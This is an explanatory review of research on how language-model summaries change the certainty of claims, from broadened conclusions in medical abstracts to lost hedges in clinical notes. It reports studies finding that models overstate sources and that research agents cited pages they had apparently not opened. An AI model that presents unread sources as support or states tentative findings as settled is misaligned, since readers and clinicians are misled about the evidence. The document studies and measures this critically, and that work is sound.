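# Do language model summaries soften or sharpen warnings and hedges?

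## Hedges, warnings and what a summary can do to them

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write new text on request. People use these models to summarize research papers, medical reports and news stories. Words that mark a claim as tentative are easy to cut from a summary because the sentence still reads well without them. A summary can therefore cover every topic in its source and still mislead the reader about how certain the source's claims are, or about how dangerous something is. Researchers have measured how often this happens and whether summaries soften or sharpen the original wording, and have tried several ways to prevent it.

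Many people see AI summaries without asking for them. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 77% of US adults said they see them at least sometimes. 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though some of that rise may come from people noticing them more. Far fewer people go to chatbots for news. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% do so at least sometimes, up from 9%, and 65% never do. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, describes a similar pattern in a survey across nine countries, where 57% had seen or used AI answers or summaries in search engines during the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news.

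KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, found that 29% of adults use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. More people probably read AI summaries about health, since search engines may also show them. In another KFF poll, 68% of respondents had sought health advice through search engines in the past year.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of respondents across 27 markets use chatbots for news, but only 4% always or often click through to the news source. By their own account, fewer than half of these users regularly see the wording that the chatbot condensed.

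### How hedges and warnings work

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual forms: modal verbs such as "may" and "could", weak verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", and attribution to someone else. Attribution is the least obvious of these. Without its first four words, "According to the manufacturer, the drug is safe" becomes the writer's own claim.

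Limits of scope, such as "in mice" or "among men over 60", also qualify a claim by narrowing what it covers. The author may still be quite certain of the narrow claim. A summary overgeneralizes when it drops the limit and applies the result to more people, times or situations than the source did.

Hedges carry information, because readers broadly agree on which expressions convey more confidence and roughly how much more. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Individual answers varied, but the most common answer rose steadily from the least confident of the 14 expressions to the most confident.

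Readers do not register every difference, however. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, ranked claims by strength to compare research papers with press coverage. Their examples about wine and cancer run from "associated with", the weakest, through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, cite later work in which readers did not consistently distinguish the three weakest phrases. Replacing "linked to" with "might increase" may therefore have little effect on what readers understand, but replacing either with "increases" probably changes it.

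Hedge words also do not account for all the doubt in a text. For *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained readers to rate the certainty of more than 1,500 scientific findings. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated with the rating at only 0.55, so it explained about 30% of the variation. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", is plainly uncertain but contains no word from the standard list of hedges. A summarizer that deletes this sentence removes the doubt without removing a listed hedge. Pei and Jurgens also found that uncertainty about whether something happens at all, or about what people should do, lowered the overall rating sharply, while vagueness about a number or the size of an effect hardly changed it.

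A warning is a statement that something could cause harm, whether or not it is hedged. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is an unhedged warning, and "the drug may damage the liver" is a hedged one. "The drug may relieve headaches" is hedged but is not a warning.

### What can happen to a claim

A summary can keep a claim at the strength the source gave it. It can state the claim more firmly, which is certainty inflation, or less firmly, which is certainty deflation. Or it can leave the claim out, which is omission. Certainty distortion covers any change in firmness, up or down. Belem, Wu and colleagues put this formally. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is then

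δ = c(output) − c(source),

so that a positive δ means inflation and a negative δ means deflation. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of outputs in which δ is not zero. In practice nobody can read c off the page, and researchers rely on human raters or on a model judge, a second language model that compares the two texts.

In one case from their data, a radiology report offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 (8B), a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease without the hedge. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had only raised as a possibility.

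The formula cannot score an omitted claim, because the output contains nothing to subtract from. A study that scores only the claims that remain in the summary can therefore report excellent fidelity for a summarizer that deletes half the warnings.

Firmness also differs from alarm. Suppose a summarizer strips the hedges from two invented sentences about a drug, "The drug may damage the liver" and "The drug appears safe in this sample". They become "The drug damages the liver" and "The drug is safe". Both claims are now more certain, but the first is more alarming than its source and the second is less so. The table adds the reverse changes.

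| Source | Summary | Certainty | Danger as presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may damage the liver | The drug damages the liver | Inflation | Greater |
| The drug appears safe in this sample | The drug is safe | Inflation | Smaller |
| The drug damages the liver | The drug may damage the liver | Deflation | Smaller |
| The drug is safe | The drug appears safe in this sample | Deflation | Greater |

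Sharpening means that the summary presents a danger as greater than the source did, and softening means that it presents the danger as smaller. Dropping a hedge sharpens if the claim asserts a danger and softens if the claim denies one. Leaving out a warning also softens, while leaving out a reassurance sharpens. So an experiment that finds certainty inflation does not show that models exaggerate risks unless we also know whether the claims asserted or denied a danger.

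Human writing gives some evidence that hedges and warnings can change independently in practice. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, matched about 800 findings from scientific papers with news sentences or tweets reporting the same finding. Raters with a degree in the field or a related one separately judged certainty, causality, generality and sensationalism (how far the wording aims at an emotional reaction). In one pair, the paper reported a correlation between fathers' talks with adolescents about weight and unhealthy dieting. In the public version, fathers became parents, adolescents became kids, and such talks "could" cause eating disorders. The claim had become broader, causal and much more worrying, but also less certain, so someone counting only hedges would have judged it more cautious.

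The totals fit this example. Certainty rose in about 33% of the pairs and sensationalism in about 44%. If the two were unrelated, they would have risen together in about 115 to 120 pairs, and they did so in 124. Wührl and colleagues are right that the two changes frequently occur together, but chance alone would produce nearly as many cases. Sensational wording is also only a rough measure of alarm, since it includes claims of miracle cures.

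### Fidelity, accuracy and calibration

A summary is faithful to its source if it states each claim as strongly as the source did, whether or not the source was right. A reader can check this by comparing the two texts, without knowing the subject. Factual accuracy depends on whether the claims are true. A faithful summary of a bad paper will be inaccurate, and a summary that overstates a tentative claim may turn out to be correct.

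In an example from June 2024, Belem, Kelly and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short passages with the same structure. In one, scientists believed it "probable" that human activities are the main driver of climate change. In the other, they believed it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. The climate headline had the scientists "conclude" this in a "comprehensive study", while the vaccine headline described a study that "suggests" a "possible link". When asked directly, ChatGPT agreed with the climate statement and disagreed with the vaccine one.

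Both headlines misrepresent the passages they summarize. The climate headline states its claim more strongly than "probable", and the vaccine headline states its claim more weakly. ChatGPT had replaced the scientists' estimate of each claim with its own. The headlines are still more accurate about the world than the passages, since human activity does drive climate change and vaccines do not cause autism.

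The experiment behind this example tested ten models of that period. Seven of them translated uncertainty expressions into probabilities much as people do. Yet their estimates of what a speaker believed depended far more than people's did on whether the statement was true. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests one reason why the same model might preserve a hedge in one sentence and lose it in the next.

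Calibration is how closely the confidence of claims matches how often they prove true. A model that attaches 80% confidence to a thousand answers and gets 800 of them right is well calibrated. Calibration concerns the model's confidence in its own answers, whereas the certainty of a summarized claim comes from the source. A model could be perfectly calibrated about the climate and still write the unfaithful climate headline. Whether a summary should repeat a source's overclaim is a separate question about what users need.

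### Exaggeration by press officers and journalists

Press officers and journalists were exaggerating scientific claims long before language models wrote summaries, and their record gives a rough baseline. Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than the paper's own, whether or not the paper was right. Compared with the papers, 40% of the press releases gave more direct advice, 33% made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, and 36% drew stronger conclusions about humans from results in animals, cells or simulations.

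Much of the exaggeration in the news stories was already in the press releases. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Experimenters now set up a similar process with language models, called a transmission chain, in which each model rewrites the previous model's output.

Other samples gave lower figures for causal claims. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found overstated causal claims in 21% of press releases from leading journals. Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the university study with releases from 2014 and 2015 and found 27%. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* puts the rate at 28% in 2014 and 13% in 2015. Practice may have improved because the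 original study drew attention to the problem, but other causes or ordinary fluctuation could also explain the drop.

The figures for advice are less reliable. In the repeat study, 51% of press releases went beyond the advice in the paper, but the coding rule would have counted a release that reported a benefit of chocolate and sensibly added that readers should not eat too much.

Only about 15% of press releases in the combined university and journal data included caveats about their advice or causal claims. When a release included a caveat, the odds that the news carried one were nearly ten times higher. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats reduced a release's news coverage or that exaggeration increased it.

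The study by Wührl, Wright and colleagues measured certainty more directly. Certainty differed between paper and report in 60% of the pairs, rising in 33% and falling in about 27%. Some of this difference must be noise, since the raters agreed with one another only moderately. Pei and Jurgens found that, overall, news reports sounded less certain than the abstracts they described, across 6,586 findings. However, they used an automatic scorer, and Belem, Wu and colleagues later found that scorers of this type rate almost everything highly and miss subtle shifts. The hand-rated figures therefore deserve more weight, though they too suggest that journalists sometimes make findings sound less certain.

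Belem, Wu and colleagues write that people inflate around 30% of findings. That is a fair round number, but it combines overstated causation with raised certainty, and it describes people who were writing for the press. Expert summaries of the same papers are a closer comparison for a language model's summaries.

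## Summaries of scientific papers make broader claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models and checked whether each contained a broader conclusion than the text it summarized. Summaries from most of the models often did. Medical experts who had summarized some of the same articles showed no clear tendency to broaden the conclusions.

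The source texts were 200 abstracts of scientific papers and 100 full articles reporting clinical studies. Half of the abstracts and all of the articles came from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The other abstracts came from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Every model received a plain request for a summary, and some also received versions that asked them to work step by step or to avoid inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee had two specialists classify every text. A third person classified 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries, and agreed closely with the other two.

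### Three ways to broaden a conclusion

A conclusion counted as "generalized" if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, used the present tense or recommended an action. Otherwise it counted as "restricted". A summary overgeneralized if it contained a generalized conclusion and its source did not.

Linguists use the term "generic" for a claim about a whole category that doesn't specify whether it covers some, most or all members, such as "Children like sweets." One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. The summary omitted the doses and the 26 weeks, and it added a claim of safety that the original conclusion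 didn't make.

The change from past to present tense is smaller. According to another abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of one kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

Some summaries turned a description into a recommendation. One abstract presented results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people with heart disease. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach. The difference is small in this case because the researchers had nearly recommended the diet themselves.

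DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, summarized an abstract about a procedure for chronic limb-threatening ischemia, a severe shortage of blood supply to a limb. The abstract concluded that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical option. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option" with significant benefits for survival without amputation. Other results in the abstract may have supported the part about amputation. But a successfully completed operation doesn't necessarily help the patient, so "effective" is a much bigger claim than "could be performed successfully". The switch to the present tense also turns safety in one group of patients into a general property of the procedure. Both changes make the claim firmer and give someone considering the operation less reason for caution.

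Broader claims are not always firmer, however. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims contained "may" or "suggests". One abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had significantly more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin, another drug against clotting. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots. The summary dropped the 90-day limit but added a hedge that the source did not have. It also turned a finding about the harm of one drug into a finding about the benefit of the other, which probably made it less alarming. The rates in this study therefore measure how often claims became broader, not how often they became more certain.

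### How often the models did it

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts, written in response to a plain request, contained one.

| Text | Generalized conclusions | Change from the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| **Older models** | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | −1 point |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | +14 points |
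| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | +30 points |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | +31 points |
| **Newer models (March 2025)** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | +11 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | +20 points |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | +21 points |
| DeepSeek | 46% | +26 points |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | +45 points |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | +69 points |

The best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. These are net figures. After a plain request, for example, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 conclusions and narrowed 2, which gives 69%. The 26% belongs to DeepSeek after a plain request. The 73% belongs to LLaMA 3.3 after a request to avoid inaccuracies, which on the whole made the problem worse. (A lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, went with fewer broad conclusions.)

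Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describes "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That claim goes beyond the study, in which the researchers tested only whether summaries were faithful to the source.

The same announcement recommends Claude because the study found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts. This is convincing for Claude 2, which broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13 across all 200 abstracts. It is much less convincing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened 22 and narrowed 2, and whose summaries contained generalized conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did. If the model were equally likely to broaden or narrow a conclusion, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

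The study's "no significant difference" comes from a regression that covered all the models and requests together. In that regression, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a p-value of 0.064, meaning roughly that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. ChatGPT-4.5 had only one more generalized summary than Claude and a p-value of 0.047, and the paper lists it among the models that overgeneralize. But Peters and Chin-Yee had set the threshold for this analysis at 0.025, which neither model meets. It seems better to treat the two models as equal and say that both probably broadened conclusions less than ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did.

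The paper also concludes that newer models tended to do worse. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, partly because the newer models summarized only the medical abstracts. The older models also summarized the other half of the sample, where 88 of 100 abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion, so a model could rarely add one. On the medical abstracts alone, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did worse than every older model when given a plain request. DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, although DeepSeek did much worse than GPT-4 Turbo when the request changed. The Claude models got steadily worse, from −1 to 11 to 20 points. So there is some sign of a trend in medicine, but no evidence about newer models in other fields.

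### Why an odds ratio of five does not mean five times as often

The comparison with people used the 100 full articles, each of which had an expert-written summary for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced 600 summaries of the same articles. The odds ratio for generalized conclusions in the models' summaries, compared with the experts', was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Both the paper and the university's announcement describe the models as nearly five times as likely to generalize.

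That description confuses odds with probability. If something happens with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another:

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the models' rate and p₀ is the experts' rate. When both rates are small, the odds are close to the probabilities and the ratio means roughly what it seems to mean. When the rates are large, the odds ratio is much bigger than the ratio of the rates.

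For LLaMA 3.3, the odds of a generalized conclusion rose much more than the frequency. Generalized conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 89% of the model's summaries, which is about 4.5 times as often. The odds rose from 0.25 to about 8.1, which is 32 times, and the regression, which adjusts for other differences, gives an odds ratio of 39. The paper describes this as a tendency 39 times greater, but it can't mean 39 times as often, because 39 times 20% would be 780%.

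With an odds ratio of 4.85, how many times more often the models generalized depends on how often the experts did. If the experts generalized in 5% of summaries, the models would do so in about 20%, four times as often. If the experts' rate was 20%, the models' would be about 55%, 2.7 times as often. If it was 50%, the models' would be about 83%, 1.7 times as often. "Five times" is therefore too high unless the experts hardly ever generalized.

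The models behind the combined figure also differed widely. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, the family whose summaries stayed closest to the abstracts.

*Journal Watch* is also a high standard for comparison, since its writers are experts addressing other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this and suggest that press officers, who have reasons to promote a finding, may generalize more. Sumner and colleagues' study of press releases is consistent with this, though the two studies' coding rules differ too much for a direct comparison. Someone who would otherwise read a press release may lose less by reading a model's summary than the odds ratio implies.

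### How readers take generic claims

Peters and Chin-Yee break down the older models' overgeneralizations by type. For each of these models and every request, the number of summaries that overgeneralized equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. Tense alone apparently decided whether a summary counted as an overgeneralization. If readers hardly notice the difference between "helped" and "helps", the overgeneralization rates exaggerate how much these summaries mislead them.

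There is direct evidence that many readers do not notice when a claim is broadened. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed 101 adults real news headlines about treatments in one of three forms, such as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking", "Exercise helped teens quit smoking" and "Exercise helps some teens quit smoking". Readers then estimated what share of the people in question would benefit. The average estimate was 54% for "helps" and 55% for "helped", with no detectable difference between them, and 50% for "helps some". Ratings of importance followed the same pattern. All the headlines reported benefits, so readers might respond differently to claims of harm.

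Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, ran a larger study that included experts and models. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and wrote each as a generic, in the past tense and with a hedge. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how widely each claim applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 chats each.

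Compared with the generic, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a claim applied by an average of 0.36 points, and a hedge lowered them by 0.30. Experts account for much of the effect, so it conflicts less with the headline study than it seems to. The drop from generic to past tense was about half a point larger among psychologists than among laypeople, and about a quarter of a point larger among biomedical researchers. Laypeople rated past-tense claims only somewhat lower than generics. Peters and colleagues concede that writing in the past tense may do less to keep laypeople from overgeneralizing than people often assume.

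Changing the past tense to the present removes information that specialists use and laypeople mostly miss. A doctor who reads "is safe" instead of "was safe" loses a clue about the study's limits, while a patient may read both versions the same way. A broadened claim that begins "the study suggests" probably misleads people less than the same claim without those words.

ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points. When people were asked which wording best reports a typical positive result, 64% of those who chose one preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 picked the second wording in 26 of 50 chats.

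Peters and colleagues suggest that models may write so many generics because they rate generics so highly. That is possible, but DeepSeek chose the bare generic in only 2 of 50 chats, even though an earlier version had broadened many conclusions in its summaries. A model's stated preference for a wording may not predict how it writes. High ratings can also be reasonable, since a model may have learned from many other studies that statins prevent heart attacks. The survey did not separate how broad a sentence sounded from whether the rater believed the finding would generalize.

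### Should a summary stay as narrow as the abstract?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay about the 2025 study, Grawitch accepts that the models broadened the wording but doubts that this is a failure. Grawitch argues that researchers write abstracts to be brief, cautious and defensible. They explain what their results might mean in the discussion section, which routinely generalizes much further, and readers expect a summary to include some of that explanation. If a summary may claim no more than the abstract does, any interpretation counts as an error, and the study cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. On this view, the experiment measures fidelity to a text but does little to show whether readers end up misled about the evidence.

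Much of this is right, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge it. They did not assess whether a broader claim was warranted, and they accept that generalizing is a normal part of science. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in that text. This seems correct for the cases that matter most. A reader who sees "safe and effective" will assume that the researchers concluded it, and cannot tell that the model inferred it.

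The premise that abstracts are the cautious part of a paper is also doubtful. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open model from OpenAI rate the strength of each paper's main claim in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model did the rating, and strength is not the same as breadth, but the result conflicts with Grawitch's picture for medicine. The 2025 data also partly conflict with that picture, because although the medical abstracts were restrained, 88% of those from the general science journals already contained a generalized conclusion.

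The models also summarized full articles, and their odds of drawing a generalized conclusion were 6.7 times those of the articles themselves. Grawitch's objection therefore applies best to the mildest cases, such as a change of tense in a sentence that keeps its other limits. It is a weak defense of a summary that drops the dose and the duration and adds the word "safe".

### Does the ranking of models still hold?

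No one appears to have directly replicated the study on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three requests on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. As Grawitch says, a test on one paper is only an anecdote.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) studied 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. An unsupported claim is not necessarily a broadened one, so this result does not test the earlier ranking, but it suggests that choosing Claude does not guarantee a faithful summary.

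The most relevant evidence comes from Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They asked AI systems to research questions and write long reports. A model judge then compared each main conclusion with the documents the report cited and scored it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The researchers considered claims that scored 3 or more materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23 to 32% of conclusions from two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45 to 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The gaps between the systems are large enough that their order is probably right.

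Unlike summarizing one abstract, this task required the systems to combine many sources, and they often had not opened the pages they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of them, and GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two GPT versions, opened 19%. Failing to open the pages does not explain the whole difference, though. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the cited documents, 51% of Claude's conclusions and 23% of GPT's still scored 3 or more.

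In 2025 the Claude models stayed closest to their sources, while ChatGPT-4o was among the worst. In the 2026 reports, Claude overstated its conclusions about twice as often as GPT. The order might still be different for single abstracts, and the newer test did not include LLaMA or DeepSeek. But the advice to choose Claude for research summaries is based on tests of models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and the closest recent evidence favors GPT.

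## Clinical notes: when a possible diagnosis becomes a definite one

A hedge in a clinical note usually concerns one patient and affects what happens next. A doctor may order another scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but start treatment after reading "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether three language models preserve this distinction when they summarize or simplify hospital records. By their count, the models kept the original level of certainty for fewer than half of the conditions they mentioned, and about two in five conditions lost their hedge entirely. The models probably do drop hedges often, but flaws in the scoring make the rate hard to know.

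### How the test scores a diagnosis

Du and colleagues took 1,200 documents from two collections of real medical records. The documents included full pathology reports and sections of discharge summaries and radiology reports. The researchers favored documents that expressed many levels of certainty, so these notes contain more hedges than ordinary ones. They extracted 9,184 pairs of a condition and the cue that shows how certain the writer was about it.

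| Level of certainty | Typical cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "evaluate for" | 706 |

Suppose a radiology report contains the phrase "possible pneumonia". A program finds "possible" in a list of cues, takes the words after it as the condition, and links "pneumonia" to its entry in a standard database of medical concepts. The pair enters the benchmark as "possibly present".

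A language model then summarizes the report. Du and colleagues search the summary for "pneumonia", a variant of the word, or another phrase with the same database entry. If they find nothing, they count the condition as omitted. If the summary contains "possible pneumonia", the level of certainty is unchanged. "Likely pneumonia" is a partial shift toward certainty, and "evaluate for pneumonia" is a shift toward more hedging. If "pneumonia" appears without a hedging cue, the summary has turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one.

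Three rates summarize the results:

retention rate = conditions found in the output ÷ all conditions in the source

uncertainty-retained rate = conditions still at the source's level ÷ conditions found in the output

conversion rate = conditions left with no cue ÷ conditions found in the output

The last two rates ignore omitted conditions.

### What the three models did

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), all released in 2025, each wrote handoff summaries, which are short accounts for the clinician taking over a patient's care, and plain-language revisions of the notes for patients or families. The table shows the results with a plain prompt. Every column except the retention rate gives a percentage of the conditions found in the output, and the last column gives the percentage that falls outside the four reported categories.

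| Model | Retention rate | Same level | Made definite | Partly firmer | More hedged | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Handoff summary** | | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 43% | 42% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 46% | 38% | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 44% | 38% | 6% | 2% | 10% |
| **Patient-friendly revision** | | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 34% | 45% | 4% | 1% | 16% |
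| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 39% | 43% | 4% | 2% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 38% | 43% | 4% | 2% | 14% |

When the models changed the level of certainty, they nearly always removed the hedge. They rarely made a claim slightly firmer, and they added hedging in only 1 to 2% of cases. Prompting them to preserve hedges helped but did not solve the problem.

On every task, every model omitted pairs more often than it converted them. Of every 100 pairs in the source notes, Gemini's handoff summaries omitted 50, kept 23 at the original level and made 19 definite. Many of those omissions may have been sensible, since the prompt asked for a concise summary and a note can list many diseases that the patient does not have.

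This benchmark's scheme has no level for "unlikely", so all its hedged claims are about conditions that may be present, and removing a hedge will usually sharpen the note. Du and colleagues do not report how many of the omitted conditions were possible illnesses and how many were denials, so we cannot tell from their results whether the summaries were more or less alarming overall than the notes.

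### A similarity score that barely moved

Du and colleagues also calculated BERTScore, a standard measure that uses a language model to match the words of one text with the most similar words in another. With the plain prompt, the outputs scored between 82 and 85%. Deleting "possible" from a note of several hundred words affects only one match, so a summary can lose its hedges and still score almost the same.

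Du and colleagues argue that BERTScore misses the problem. They are right about the score on its own, since nobody who saw 82% would guess that so many conditions had lost their uncertainty cues. But the ranking is more informative than they suggest. The six combinations of model and task rank in almost the same order on BERTScore as on the uncertainty-retained rate, probably because both are higher when outputs stay close to the source's wording. However, the gap between best and worst is under 3 points on BERTScore and about 12 points on the uncertainty-retained rate.

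### Recognizing a hedge is easier than keeping it

The models might lose hedges because they misinterpret them. To test this, Du and colleagues gave 500 short excerpts, 100 from each level of certainty, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to classify how certain the writer was about a named condition. Its answer matched the benchmark's label 78.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did best on conditions that were certainly absent and worst on those possibly present. When it had to rank several conditions from the most to the least firmly stated, it got the whole order right 86% of the time with two conditions and 48% with five.

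Du and colleagues infer that the model can recognize uncertainty but does not prioritize preserving it when writing. That seems plausible, but the direct test was also much easier than summarizing. The prompt defined the five levels, named the condition and supplied only a short excerpt, while a summarizer has to handle a whole document without being told that certainty matters.

Some of the model's errors may also reflect ambiguity in the words. *Communication in radiology* cites earlier research in which radiologists and referring physicians agreed poorly on how to rank 15 expressions of probability, so doctors might also confuse "probable" with "possible". Dropping the hedge altogether is a much larger change, which most readers would notice if they compared the two texts.

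### Why "two in five" is uncertain

Du and colleagues labeled the notes with fixed rules to avoid relying on one language model to grade another, but the labels are rough. Two of the researchers, who had medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged that the program had extracted about 82% of them correctly. Du and colleagues report no similar check of how they scored certainty in the models' outputs, and the conversion rate depends on that scoring.

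The list of cues has gaps that could greatly affect the scores. It includes "might be" and "may represent" but not "might have", and it includes "no" and "absent" but not "not". If Du and colleagues used the same list to score the outputs, "You might have pneumonia" and "You do not have pneumonia" would both count as definite statements that the patient has pneumonia. Sentences like these are natural in a text for patients, which could be one reason patient-friendly revisions scored worse than handoff summaries.

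About 35% of the pairs are plain denials such as "no pneumonia", which are already definite. A model could make such a claim "definite" in the study's sense only by dropping the "no", which would reverse the meaning. Gemini identified negations almost perfectly in the direct test, so it seems unlikely to have made this mistake often. The models more likely reworded some denials in ways the scoring did not recognize.

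The effect on the results could be large in either direction. Suppose negations make up 35% of the conditions in Gemini's handoff summaries, as they do in the source. If Gemini preserved every negation, all the conversions were among the other conditions, 59% of which became definite. If the scoring wrongly counted every negation as a conversion, only about 5% of the other conditions became definite. Both cases are extreme, but the published results do not show where between them the true figure lies. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues also had models rewrite sentences from radiology reports, but they separated hedged findings from firm ones first, so this kind of mixing is less of a problem there.

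The benchmark also has no level for a condition that the clinician states outright as present. An account of a hospital stay might begin with "possible pneumonia" and later record that tests confirmed it. A good handoff summary would then report pneumonia. If the benchmark includes only the earlier, hedged mention, its scoring would penalize the summary for reporting the confirmed diagnosis.

The reported retention rate is probably too low, especially for the revisions. A patient-friendly text might replace "pulmonary embolism" with "a clot in the lung", and the search would count the condition as omitted unless the database linked the two phrases. The four reported categories should cover every condition found in an output, but with the plain prompt they add up to only 84 to 92%, and Du and colleagues do not explain the rest.

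The handoff summaries provide the better evidence, because text for clinicians is more likely to repeat the phrases on the list. Their conversion rates were still 38 to 42%, which is good reason to think that hedges often disappear but not a reliable estimate of how often a possible diagnosis becomes a definite one. A judge that compares meanings could give a better estimate. The scoring instructions in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) take this approach and count a change in certainty only if it is clinically meaningful, such as "possible pneumonia" becoming "pneumonia".

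### Hedges in spoken language

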